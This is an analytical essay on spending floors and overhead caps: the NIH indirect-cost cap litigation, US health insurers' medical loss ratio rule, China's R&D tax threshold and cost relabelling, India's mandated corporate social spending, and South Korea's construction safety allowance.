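Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* that institutions often negotiate indirect cost rates of 50% to 70%. For a project with $1 million of direct costs and a 60% rate that applies to all of them, the 15% cap would cut the indirect payment from $600,000 to $150,000 and the whole grant by 28%.

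NIH expected its cap on indirect research costs to save $4 billion, which it planned to spend on direct research costs, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. If universities could run the same laboratories for less, the savings would have paid for more research. Universities argued in court that the cap would endanger their research and staff. The courts blocked the cap, so we have only forecasts of what universities would have cut, mostly from parties to the lawsuits.

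The first Trump administration had proposed a 10% cap on overhead in 2017, partly to bring NIH's rate closer to what private foundations pay, according to Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*. This resembles the last step of the starvation cycle, in which one funder uses another's low rate as a reason to lower its own. But a foundation can pay 10% because other funders cover the rest of a laboratory's overhead. If the largest funder also pays only 10%, there may be nobody left to cover the rest. Congress rejected the proposal and added a provision barring such caps to NIH's funding law.

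That provision decided the 2025 case. Twenty-two state attorneys general sued, as did medical associations and universities, and a federal judge in Boston permanently blocked the cap in April 2025. In January 2026 an appeals court unanimously agreed that NIH had violated both the funding law and its own regulations. The administration let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass, so the ruling stands. The ruling doesn't settle whether 15% is a sensible rate. Holland & Knight's *The NIH-Proposed 15 Percent Indirect Cost Rate Cap Is Out* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that NIH has other lawful ways to change rates.

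Judges also blocked 15% caps at the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation. In August 2026, a judge ordered the government to pay the legal costs of the association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research funds*).

Congress has also restricted changes to indirect cost rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* lists 2026 laws that require several agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, to keep using negotiated rates. The Pentagon cannot change its rates until it has worked with researchers on an alternative. The ban on changes at NIH and some other agencies originally ran to 30 September 2026. Stopgap funding laws normally carry such conditions forward, so the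 ban probably still applies.

The White House budget office's proposed rewrite of the grant rules would not change negotiated rates. Three university associations, COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), warn that it would still reduce payments for indirect costs, because it disallows some costs that universities can now claim. Subscriptions to academic periodicals, for example, would no longer qualify. As in Ethiopia, the definition of an eligible cost can matter as much as the percentage.

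Congress has acknowledged "room for improvement" in the present system, especially in how clearly universities account for overhead costs. Research associations have proposed an alternative, the Financial Accountability in Research model. According to the American Institute of Physics, the budget office objects that this model might increase overhead payments to large organisations.

Congress's block on the rewrite, part of a stopgap law of 1 September 2026, expires on 11 December. Lieberman (2026), in *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*, reports that the proposal had attracted nearly half a million public comments. In November, the biologists' association AIBS urged scientists to write to their representatives, in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). By 3 December the budget office had asked Congress for another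 stopgap, lasting until 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The rewrite will stay blocked until then only if Congress passes the extension and keeps the block in it.

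## Minimum claims spending for health insurers

US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical claims and improving care, or refund the difference to their customers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 introduced this minimum medical loss ratio, which took effect in 2011. Insurers file separate accounts for each state, so researchers can check whether a higher ratio came from higher claims or lower premiums.

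### How the ratio and the rebate work

The floor is 80% for insurance sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for insurance sold to large employers. Insurers calculate the ratio across all their business in each state and market, so a single plan can fall below the floor without triggering a rebate. The rule doesn't cover plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims. About two-thirds of people with insurance through work are in these plans, according to *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates* (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, 2026).

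The federal formula, set out in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, is

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees).

Quality improvement includes programmes that prevent hospital readmissions, reduce medical errors or promote wellness. The formula also adjusts premiums for payments from insurers with healthier customers to those with sicker ones. Marketing, ordinary administration and profit must come out of the remaining 15% or 20%.

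Suppose an insurer in the individual market collects $110 million in premiums and owes $10 million in taxes and fees. It pays $78 million in claims and spends $1 million on quality improvement. Claims are only 71% of its premiums, but its official ratio is $79 million divided by $100 million, or 79%. This is one percentage point below the 80% minimum, so the insurer owes its customers 1% of $100 million, or $1 million.

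A few very ill patients can change a small insurer's ratio a lot. The rule therefore exempts insurers with fewer than 1,000 enrollees in a market and adds an allowance to the ratios of those with up to 75,000 (Zhao, 2021, *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation and Insurer Pricing*). Regulators also average three years of results. An insurer with ratios of 75%, 78% and 90% on equal premiums averages 81% and owes no rebate. Averaging can also leave an insurer owing a rebate after a bad year. Insurers in the individual market spent an average of 93% of premiums on claims in 2025, but some expected to pay rebates in 2026 because they had been very profitable in 2023 and 2024.

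### Why higher claims can allow higher profits

Leave taxes and quality improvement aside, and let C be claims, P premiums and m the floor. The rule requires C ≥ mP, so premiums can be at most C/m, and

P − C ≤ C(1/m − 1).

An insurer's margin is what remains of premiums after claims, and it pays for administration and profit. A minimum claims ratio limits this margin as a percentage of premiums, but not in dollars. If insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on claims, $100 of claims allows a margin of up to $25, and $110 of claims allows up to $27.50. If administration costs $15 either way, the maximum profit rises from $10 to $12.50.

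The insurer earns the larger margin only if customers pay $137.50 instead of $125. The incentive is therefore strongest for an insurer with little competition, whose customers would pay more than the floor allows it to charge. An insurer that already spends 93% of premiums on claims gains nothing by spending more.

An insurer below the floor has less reason to control costs even if it can't raise premiums. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums and could pay a claims reviewer $1 to reduce claims from $79 to $76. Without the rule, hiring the reviewer would add $2 to its profit. With an 80% floor, the $3 saved would go to customers as a larger rebate, so hiring the reviewer would reduce its profit by $1.

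*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) showed that the floor is equivalent to an older rule that let monopolies such as electricity companies charge their costs plus a markup, which encouraged them to pad their costs. In the paper's model, a monopoly insurer chooses both its price and how hard it works to keep claims down. If the floor binds, the insurer puts in less effort and total claims rise, but premiums can rise or fall. Suppose claims are $90 and the premium is $120, a ratio of 75%. To reach 80%, the insurer could cut the premium to $112.50, or keep it at $120 and let claims rise to $96.

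### What happened to claims and premiums

To find out which of these things insurers did, Cicala and colleagues used the introduction of the federal floor as a natural experiment. They compared insurers whose average ratio in 2006–2010 was below the new floor with insurers that already met it or were exempt. If both groups would otherwise have continued on their earlier paths, any sudden difference after 2010 should come from the rule. The data covered 2005 to 2013, before the government opened its new insurance marketplaces in 2014.

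| Individual market, change relative to other insurers | 2011–2013 average | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio | +7.3 percentage points | +9.4 percentage points |
| Claims per person | +6.8% | +11.2% |
| Premiums per person | −2.5% (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.8% (not distinguishable from zero) |

The affected insurers had been about eight points below the floor on average, so they closed most of the gap. Insurers further below the floor raised their claims more, by an extra 0.7% for each point of distance on average, and by 1% in 2013. In the group market, which combines small and large employers, claims rose by about 2%, but this estimate is imprecise. The two kinds of employer have different floors, but data from before 2011 didn't separate them.

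The study found that premiums were "unaffected", but its average estimate for the individual market is consistent with anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 2%. Some insurers also seem to have cut premiums in the first year and then raised them again. Still, the study found no sign of the clear and lasting fall in premiums that the rule's supporters had hoped for.

The insurers could not have reached the floor just by relabelling administration as quality improvement, because quality improvement spending was only about 1% of premiums. The rise in claims is also unlikely to be due to new customers being sicker. Even if enrolment had grown by 20%, about the highest growth consistent with the data, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to account for the rise.

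The remaining explanations are more generous coverage and less effort to control costs. If a plan starts paying 80% of a $1,000 hospital bill instead of 70%, the insurer's claims rise by 14% without any extra treatment or any increase in the hospital's price. The patient saves $100 and may be better off if the premium stays the same. If the insurer instead stops bargaining and the hospital charges $1,140, claims rise by about the same amount, but the extra money buys no additional care or coverage. Cicala and colleagues had no data on what patients paid, so they could not separate these explanations and made no claim about whether the rule did more harm than good. Their result shows that insurers met the floor mostly by paying more in claims, but not how much of the extra money was wasted.

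They did find that the affected insurers' administrative costs fell by roughly 13%, though they had only one earlier year for comparison. Insurers may have cut the staff who negotiate prices and check claims. Zhao studied this possibility in the marketplaces that opened in 2014, using a model of bargaining between insurers and healthcare providers. She estimated that the rule led to higher prices for care and higher premiums. In her model, the rule would have lowered premiums if prices for care had been fixed. These marketplaces had never existed without the rule, and Zhao did not observe the negotiated prices, so her estimates depend heavily on the model.

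### Movement towards the floor from both sides

After 2011, insurers' ratios clustered around 80%, as ratios tend to do around a limit. The share of people with individual coverage whose insurer was below that level fell from about 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013.

A floor might also encourage insurers that already meet it to spend less. Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe (2020), in *Health Insurers’ Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act*, found signs of this in reports from around 2,000 plans a year between 2011 and 2015. Plans below the floor tended to raise their ratios the next year, and plans above it tended to lower theirs. Callaghan and colleagues concluded that insurers above the floor were letting their ratios fall towards it to increase profits. Of the plans below the floor in a given year, 52% later met it, while 14% of those meeting it later fell below.

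Chance could produce a similar pattern. A plan with unusually expensive patients one year will probably have a lower ratio the next, with or without the rule. Callaghan and colleagues had no comparable data from before 2011, so they couldn't check whether ratios had moved towards 80% or 85% before the floor existed. Cicala and colleagues, who had earlier data, saw little change between 2010 and 2013 among insurers already above the floor. The evidence that the floor raised ratios is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lowered them.

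Insurers can also change the ratio without changing the care that patients receive. At the end of each year, they have to estimate what they owe for treatment that hasn't been billed yet, and they can adjust those estimates. Plummer and Wempe (2021), in *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?*, estimated what each plan would have reported without this discretion. Plans that would have been below the floor overstated their claims, which reduced rebates for 2011–2013 by $190 million to $325 million, or 10–17% of the amount actually paid. Plans well above the floor understated their claims, which raised their reported profits by an average of 14–34% of pre-tax earnings.

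Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ ‘Gaming’ of Obamacare Provision Seen Boosting Premiums* (2022) described complaints from federal agencies, academics and employer groups that some insurers were avoiding rebates by giving medical providers unwarranted bonuses.

### Payments to clinics and pharmacies with the same owner

An insurer that overpays an independent clinic loses the extra money. If its parent company also owns the clinic, the extra money stays in the group but still counts as a claim. The price one part of a group charges another is called a transfer price.

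Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and must spend at least 80% of it on claims. It buys $40 million of care from clinics its parent company owns, then raises the price it pays them by 10%, though the clinics' costs stay the same.

| $ million | Market price | 10% more for its own clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Claims paid to independent providers | 36 | 36 |
| Claims paid to the group's clinics | 40 | 44 |
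| Medical loss ratio | 76% | 80% |
| Rebate to customers | 4 | 0 |
| Administration | 12 | 12 |
| Insurer's profit | 8 | 8 |
| Clinics' extra profit | 0 | 4 |

The parent company gains the $4 million that customers would have received, and patients get the same care.

The opportunity has grown as insurers have bought medical businesses. Brookings' *Related businesses and preservation of Medicare’s Medical Loss Ratio rules* examined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise use the government's Medicare programme, mostly older Americans. These plans have an 85% floor and repay any shortfall to the government. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare sent 17% of its spending to related businesses, more than double its 2016 share. CVS/Aetna's share was about 13%, a fivefold rise. More recently, UnitedHealth Group's revenue from transactions between its own businesses rose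 from $58.5 billion to $136.4 billion in five years, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Viewpoint*. But a group that buys more clinics will have more internal payments even if it charges market prices.

Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, compared the prices that UnitedHealthcare and rival insurers pay physician practices. UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare, the largest private insurer in the US, and Optum, which has more than 90,000 employed or affiliated physicians. The researchers used rivals' prices as a benchmark because UnitedHealthcare might pay Optum more simply because Optum's practices are expensive. In 2024, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than rivals did and other practices 38% more, according to Healthcare Dive. Relative to rivals' prices, it therefore paid Optum about 17% more than it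 paid other practices (1.62 / 1.38 ≈ 1.17). This gap was 61% in markets where UnitedHealthcare had a share of at least 25%.

UnitedHealth Group called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it paid Optum in line with other providers, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Arnold and Fulton call their result only a possible sign of gaming. They also suggest that UnitedHealthcare may be trying to weaken rival practices. Either motive could lead UnitedHealthcare to pay Optum higher prices, and Arnold and Fulton didn't test whether the gap was larger where the insurer was close to the floor.

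A group can also get around the floor without inflating prices. Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan pays its own clinics a fixed 85% of premiums to look after its members. The plan meets the floor whatever the clinics spend. If they treat everyone for 75% of premiums, the group keeps the other 10% as clinic profit, on top of the plan's 15%. Becker's Payer Issues cites a report from Connecticut that UnitedHealthcare pays an Optum network a fixed percentage of Medicare Advantage premiums, though it doesn't give the percentage.

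Clinics that bear the financial risk of their patients' medical costs profit by keeping those costs down, unlike an insurer that raises claims to reach the required minimum. UnitedHealth Group (2026) argues that its own clinics, which are paid this way, have clear incentives to keep patients healthy, whereas hospitals that own clinics earn more from admissions. This may well be true, but it doesn't restore the limit on profit, because the group can keep the savings.

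In *Hospital–Medicare Advantage vertical integration and medical loss ratios*, Bejarano, Meyers and colleagues (2026) studied 173 Medicare Advantage parent organisations between 2021 and 2024. The average ratio was 94.3% for those owned by hospitals and 89.7% for those without hospital ties. Inflated prices paid to affiliated hospitals should raise both the ratio and claims per member, but the hospital-owned organisations had slightly lower claims per member ($12,230 against $12,537). Their ratios were higher because their premiums were lower by a larger margin. Organisations with hospital ties but an insurer as the parent had the lowest average ratio, 86.7%. They could still be inflating prices, since an insurer that wants to avoid penalties only has to reach 85%.

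*Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* (Hua and Cho, 2026) found that marketplace insurers linked to healthcare providers had ratios 5.8 points higher than others after adjusting for size, plan type, state and year. The provider-linked insurers also scored 0.65 stars higher on the government's five-star quality scale, which suggests that they weren't simply inflating their claims. Across all insurers, a ratio 10 points higher was associated with only 0.15 more stars, so the ratio is a poor guide to quality.

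The Brookings paper proposes that Medicare make insurers disclose their transfer prices and compare them with what unrelated companies would charge. Medicare's fee schedules could serve as the benchmark for doctors and hospitals, because Medicare Advantage plans usually pay similar prices. Drugs would be harder to benchmark because their pricing is much more complicated. The government asked for comments on loss ratios and ownership in its proposed rules for 2026. The final rules left it unclear whether several proposed changes to loss ratio reporting would go ahead, according to AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals. The loss ratio changes that Holland & Knight (2026) list from the 2027 rules concern drug payments, so the government does not seem to have acted on transfer prices yet.

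### Rebates and the case for the floor

The clearest benefit to consumers is the rebates that insurers have paid. McGough and colleagues count $14.4 billion since 2012 and estimate another $759 million for 2026. In 2025, rebates went to 5.1 million people with individual coverage, who received $233 on average, and to 3.5 million with employer coverage.

Rebates are most useful when insurers misjudge their costs. *How the ACA's Medical Loss Ratio Rule Protects Consumers and Insurers* (Hall and McCue, 2019) reports that many insurers set premiums too low in 2015 and 2016, when they were still learning about the new individual market. In 2018, after the government ended payments that subsidised care for poorer customers, insurers raised premiums steeply and made large profits. Those profits contributed to record rebates of $2.5 billion in 2020. Marketplace premiums rose by more than 20% for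 2026, and if insurers have overcharged again, the rule will make them return some of the excess.

The floor also seems to have reduced overhead. McCue and Hall found that insurers cut administrative and sales costs, such as brokers' fees, by $1.4 billion in the first two years without increasing their profit margins. Lower brokers' fees probably save customers money. Cutting the staff who bargain with hospitals would also reduce overhead, but customers could lose more through higher prices for care than they save.

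Federal officials claim larger savings, which they estimate by taking current claims and calculating what premiums would have been at insurers' pre-2011 loss ratios. In the earlier example, the insurer kept its premium at $120 and let claims rise from $90 to $96. At the old 75% ratio, $96 of claims would mean a premium of $128, so officials would count a saving of $8. But without the rule, claims would have been $90 and the premium still $120, so customers saved nothing on premiums, though they may have got $6 more care or coverage.

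Rebates can also mislead as a measure of how much the floor matters. An insurer pays no rebate if it reaches the floor by cutting premiums or letting claims rise. Insurers owed $397 million in rebates for 2015, about 0.1% of the $344 billion in premiums that Callaghan and colleagues recorded. That small share is consistent with the floor having a large effect on premiums or claims, or very little effect on either.

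## Minimum spending on research, social causes and safety in firms

Health insurers did little relabelling to reach their spending floor, but Chinese manufacturers relied on it more. When the government offered a large tax cut to firms that spent enough on research, firms did more research but also reported office costs as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated the size of both responses using tax returns from about 300,000 firms a year between 2008 and 2011.

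### A tax cut for firms above a research threshold

The tax cut came from the InnoCom programme, which taxed certified high-tech firms at 15% of their profits. The ordinary rate was 33% for domestic firms until 2008 and 25% afterwards. To qualify, a firm had to spend at least 5% of its revenue on research and development. In 2008 the government replaced this threshold with three, and the highest applied to smaller firms.

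Firms just below the threshold had a lot to gain from reaching it. Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, spends 25 million on research and makes a profit of 80 million. At the ordinary 25% tax rate, it keeps 60 million. If it spends another 5 million on research, it reaches the 3% threshold for large firms. Its profit falls to 75 million, but at the reduced 15% rate it keeps 63.75 million. The firm ends up 3.75 million better off after tax, even if the extra research produces nothing useful.

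Chen and colleagues counted firms at each level of research spending and found spikes at 3%, 4% and 6% after the 2008 reform, with each size group bunching only at its own threshold. Before 2008 the only spike was at 5%. A preference for round numbers can't explain this pattern, because it would lead firms of every size to bunch at the same percentages. Large foreign-owned firms provide another check. They already paid low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to join the programme, and they didn't bunch anywhere. Once the reform took away their low rates, they bunched at 3%.

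Chen and colleagues then used Kleven and Waseem's method to estimate what firms would have reported without the programme. The table shows their estimates for 2011 and a fall in other administrative costs at each threshold.

| Annual sales | Research threshold | Rise in average reported research near the threshold | Firms within reach that stayed below it | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
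|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 80% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50–200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 57% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 50% | 0.8% of sales |

Half of the large firms within reach of the threshold, and most of the small ones, passed up a very generous offer. Besides spending enough on research, a firm had to earn 60% of its sales from high-tech products, employ enough graduates and researchers, apply for certification and go through a special audit.

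### Separating new research from relabelled administration

Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. An accountant can therefore relabel a manager's trip as research without changing the invoice or total administrative expenses. But tax returns list research separately, so Chen and colleagues could see what happened to the other administrative expenses.

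A firm's other administrative costs should stay about the same if it really does more research, but fall by the amount moved if it relabels some of them as research. Chen and colleagues found that these costs fell suddenly at each size group's own threshold but not at the thresholds for other groups. For large firms, the fall equalled about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

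They also found no sign that firms hid sales to raise their research share, or reported extra sales to reach a larger size class with a lower threshold. Chinese firms pay value-added tax, so the tax office has invoices from both sides of a transaction, and managers don't like to report low sales because their superiors judge them by sales. Costs outside administration didn't change either. Firms seem to have gamed the ratio only by misreporting administrative costs, which left no trace in anyone else's records.

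Some of the fall may have an innocent explanation. A firm that wants the tax cut may find research in its accounts that it had never classified as such, or it may really cut its office costs to pay for research. Chen and colleagues tested this by assuming that a quarter of the fall was real, and their other results hardly changed. The real share could be larger, and they had no audits of individual firms to check. The firms at the threshold had also chosen to join the programme, so simply comparing them with firms below the threshold doesn't show exactly what the programme caused.

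To estimate relabelling from the fall in other administrative costs, they built a model in which firms could reach the threshold with real research, relabelled costs or both. They adjusted the model until its simulated firms resembled the real ones in how much research they reported, how strongly they bunched, how productive they were and how far those administrative costs fell. They used only large firms, which did more than 80% of all research.

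On average, relabelling accounted for 24.2% of the research that participating firms reported. The share was 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms and 42.3% at the ninetieth. Firms that found it expensive to expand their research, for example because they had few promising projects, relabelled more. The model also implies that overstating research a little is easy but overstating it a lot is very costly, which supports the earlier relabelling model's assumption of rising costs.

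Relabelled costs can make up only a quarter of a firm's reported research spending but most of the reported increase. Suppose a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan reports 30 million of research, and relabelled costs make up the average share, about 7.3 million. The other 22.7 million is real. If the firm's real research rose by 16.4%, the median in the model, it used to spend 19.5 million. The firm now reports 10.5 million more than before, but only 3.2 million of that is new research. An official who saw the reported figures would have thought the programme's effect was about three times its real size. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median.

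### What the extra research achieved

Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling a firm's real research raises its productivity (how much it produces from given amounts of labour and capital) by 9%. Earlier estimates, mostly from richer countries, range from 2% to 17%. Firms near the threshold became about 0.8% more productive on average, including those that didn't join.

Relabelling also makes research look less useful than it is. If a firm reports twice as much research and half of the increase is travel expenses, its productivity will rise by less than its reported spending suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why the return on Chinese research has looked low. Their own estimate still depends on a model that has to separate the benefits of research from the tendency of more productive firms to join. Participating firms were 13.5% more productive than the firms near the threshold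 that stayed out.

They also used the model to simulate other versions of the programme. A bigger tax cut brought in more real research, but relabelling grew faster. With a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of reported research by almost ten percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 2% drew in firms that found it much harder to increase their research, so the government paid more for less research.

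Economists usually recommend a tax credit that pays a little for every yuan of research, rather than a notch, or threshold. In the simulations, the credit worked better when relabelling was difficult, but the threshold could work better when it was easy. Every firm that does research can claim a credit, so inspectors can check each one less closely. A threshold leaves them fewer firms to check, which helps only if they carry out the checks. China improved enforcement in 2008 by bringing the finance ministry and the tax authority into a certification process that local science offices had run alone.

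It is less clear that the programme was worth its cost. In the model, the lost tax revenue and distorted decisions left the country worse off if the research didn't benefit other firms. The programme would break even if doubling the average firm's research raised everyone's productivity by 6.9% through the spread of knowledge. Many studies have found effects at least that large, so the programme could well have been worthwhile even with the relabelling.

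### India's 2% rule for social spending

In 2013 India became the first country to tell firms to spend a fixed share of their profits on social causes. Section 135 of its Companies Act set the share at 2% of a firm's average pre-tax profit from its Indian business over the previous three years. The rule first applied to the financial year that ended in March 2015. According to *Beyond disclosure*, it was expected to cover more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion of spending.

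*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) describes the original rule, which applied to any firm with a net worth above 5 billion rupees, sales above 10 billion or a net profit above 50 million (about $770,000). The profit test usually determined whether a firm was covered, and about half of the firms in the data met it, so the rule applied to many firms besides the largest. Each covered firm had to set up a board committee to plan the spending. It could choose from a broad list of causes, including education, health, the environment, the arts and technology incubators at public universities. Spending in the normal course of business didn't count.

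A firm that spent less than the required 2% could avoid a penalty by explaining why, a rule known as "comply or explain". It was unclear who would judge the explanation, or by what standard. A firm that gave none faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that, or 374,000 rupees over a year. That was much less than the 1 million rupees that a firm with average profits of 50 million was supposed to spend, although every responsible officer also faced a fine. Firms that complied presumably had other reasons, such as concern about what the public and the government would think of them. India tightened the rule with amendments that took effect in 2021, and firms can no longer keep the unspent money.

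Most firms didn't have to publish their social spending before the rule took effect, which makes it hard to measure the change. The largest 100 firms are an exception, because India's securities regulator had made them disclose it a year earlier. Dharmapala and Khanna found that firms in this group spending less than 2% increased their spending, while those spending more than 2% cut theirs towards 2%. The increases were larger than the cuts, so the group's total spending rose.

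Chance swings in spending made the insurers' movement towards 80% hard to interpret, but Dharmapala and Khanna ran extra tests and concluded that such swings didn't seem to explain the cuts. Their evidence comes from a small group of unusually large firms and a single year before the law. It is still better evidence than the insurance studies offer that a minimum can lead those already above it to spend less.

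For the wider population of firms, the study used voluntary disclosures from 2012 to 2015 and counted missing figures as zero. Social spending rose significantly among firms the law covered, mostly because more of them spent something. Some may already have been giving money without disclosing it, so part of the increase may only have been in reporting. The result for the largest 100 firms doesn't have this weakness.

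### Social spending as a substitute for advertising

Firms that gave generously before the law may have been trying to impress customers, who have less reason to admire giving that is required. Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri compared firms' spending before and after the law in *Does Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* According to Columbia Business School's summary of the study, firms that had been high spenders by choice cut their social spending and spent more on advertising, and their share prices fell by about 1% and their return on assets by 8% on average. Advertising therefore doesn't seem to have fully replaced what they lost.

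Dharmapala and Khanna found that, among all firms covered by the law, the share that advertised at all fell. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two can both be right because social spending and advertising serve the same purpose. Most of the firms covered by the law had not been generous before. A firm that suddenly has to pay for a school can put its name on the building and may decide it no longer needs a small advertising budget. A firm that already paid for schools has lost a way to stand out and has to find another.

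Relabelling could also reduce reported advertising, for instance if a firm moved its sponsorship of a sports event into its social budget. The Indian studies don't include a test for this like the one Chen and colleagues used in China. But relabelling seems less likely to explain the pattern that Dharmapala and Khanna found, because a firm that moved part of its advertising budget would still report some advertising.

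Investors thought the rule would cost firms money. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that when the government first announced a compulsory version, on 6 August 2010, firms just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value compared with firms just below it, which should otherwise be similar. A permanent charge of 2% of profits ought to reduce a firm's value by about 2%, and committees and paperwork could account for the rest. Later announcements, including the softening to comply or explain, had no detectable effect. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, also found that the compulsory spending hurt shareholders.

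That is a cost to set against the benefits, which these studies didn't measure. They tracked spending and share prices, not whether the schools and clinics helped anyone. The 2% floor raised total spending among the largest firms, but the most generous firms cut back. If those firms had also been choosing the best projects, the country could have gained less than the increase in spending suggests.

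### South Korea's safety allowance for building sites

South Korea has set a minimum for safety spending in construction since 1988. Every contract above a certain size must include a separate allowance for protecting workers. The allowance is part of the contract price, so a builder can't win the job by leaving out guardrails. This protection may weaken when main contractors hand work to subcontractors, who hand it on again. Lee and Ham (2025), in *A Collaborative Model for Securing Occupational Safety and Health Management Costs*, study how cost-cutting affects safety money at these levels of subcontracting.

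*A roadmap to improve usage items to enhance the operational effectiveness* (Lim, Won and colleagues, 2023) explains how the safety allowance is calculated. The base is the project's direct labour and material costs, or 70% of the total construction cost if the client can't work those out, as when one firm both designs and builds the project. The government multiplies the base by a rate that depends on the type and size of the project. At the time, the rates for larger projects ranged from 1.27% for special construction to 2.44% for heavy construction. An ordinary building with 10 billion won of labour and material costs, at a rate of 1.97%, needed a safety allowance of 197 million won.

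The schedule avoids one of the problems with thresholds. The rate for this kind of building was 2.93% up to 500 million won and 1.86% above that, so a builder crossing the line would have seen the allowance drop from 14.65 million won to 9.3 million. The government therefore added a fixed 5.349 million won to the lower rate, which makes the two amounts meet at the line. Nobody gains by keeping a project slightly larger or smaller. (There was still a jump for projects that had to hire a health manager, whose rate was 2.15%.)

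Builders can spend the allowance on eight things:

- wages of safety managers
- safety facilities, such as guardrails
- protective equipment
- safety inspections of the site
- training
- workers' health
- advice from accident prevention agencies
- safety staff at the company's headquarters

The client doesn't pay for spending outside the list. The rules exclude anything that also helps get the work done, however much safer it makes the site. A head lamp doesn't qualify, because it helps people work in the dark as well as see where they are going. The version of the rules that Lim and colleagues studied allowed ice makers only from June to October, although workers also suffered from heat in other months.

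This is about as strict as a definition of safety spending can get, and it makes relabelling harder. A builder can't charge ordinary lighting to the safety account, for example. But it also stops builders from buying some things that would prevent accidents. *The Current Status and Problem Analysis of the Occupational Safety and Health Expenses in Construction* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2010) describes builders constantly asking officials for rulings on items that were clearly for safety but missing from the list, because they feared being accused of misuse.

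Lim and colleagues collected 57 items that people in the industry wanted to add to the list, 24 of them "smart" products such as vests with airbags for falls. They asked 21 officials, builders and safety specialists about the list, and 18 agreed that it needed to change. The other three worried that builders would spend the money on gadgets and run short of basic equipment. That objection makes sense with a fixed allowance, since money spent on airbag vests leaves less for guardrails. Lim and colleagues favoured adding items in stages, and sometimes only for certain projects. For example, traffic cones would qualify on small roadside jobs, where they separate workers from cars, but on a large site they could use up too much of the budget.

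A percentage of cost is also a crude guide to what a site needs. A builder who finds cheaper steel gets a smaller safety allowance, even though the scaffolding is just as high. Park, Kim and Chun (2025), in *Occupational Safety and Health Management Expenses for Large-scale Construction Projects in Korea*, compared the fixed rates with actual conditions on large projects and found a gap. Shortfalls have been a particular problem in civil works such as roads and landscaping. The government revised the rates in 2024 and 2025. *Operational Status of OSH Management Costs and an Assessment of the Revised Costing Standards* used records from 144 public housing corporation sites to examine whether the revision helped.

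### Whether the Korean allowance has reduced accidents

Researchers disagree about how well the allowance has worked, partly because they looked at different years. Jung, Lee and Kim, in *The Effect of Occupational Safety and Health Expenses on Safety Accident Prevention in Construction*, credit it with a significant reduction in injuries since 1988, although accident rates across all industries were also falling over that period. Lim and colleagues point out that deaths in construction rose from 1.30 per 10,000 workers in 2015 to 2.00 in 2020, when the industry's accident rate was about twice the average for all industries.

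Neither trend is strong evidence of the allowance's effect, because the allowance covers nearly the whole industry and there is no similar group of Korean builders without it. Accidents might have fallen after 1988 because of better machinery, and they might have risen even faster after 2015 if builders had been free to spend nothing. Nor is the rise in deaths in the years after 2014, when the government raised the rates for the first time, good evidence that the higher rates caused it.

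Another approach is to compare building sites with each other. *The Benefit Cost Analysis of the Accident Prevention Cost in Construction Work* (2005) surveyed 526 sites and used regression to produce a formula that predicts the number and cost of accidents from spending on prevention. Such a formula could help a builder set a budget, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Dangerous sites tend to spend more on safety and also have more accidents, which would make the spending look less effective than it is. Well-run firms that both spend more and supervise better would make it look more effective.

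*A Study on the Actual Condition of OSH Expenses Appropriation in the Construction Industry* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2016) counts 22 revisions of the rule since 1988 and treats them as a sign that the allowance can prevent accidents effectively. It seems at least as likely that officials kept revising the rule because it kept causing problems.

The revisions probably allowed a better test. When the government changes the rate for one type of construction and not another, researchers can compare changes in accidents between the two, much as Cicala and colleagues compared insurers above and below the floor. They would also need records of what builders bought, to tell a site with more guardrails from one that only charged more to the safety account.

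### Safety funds in China and security budgets in South Korea

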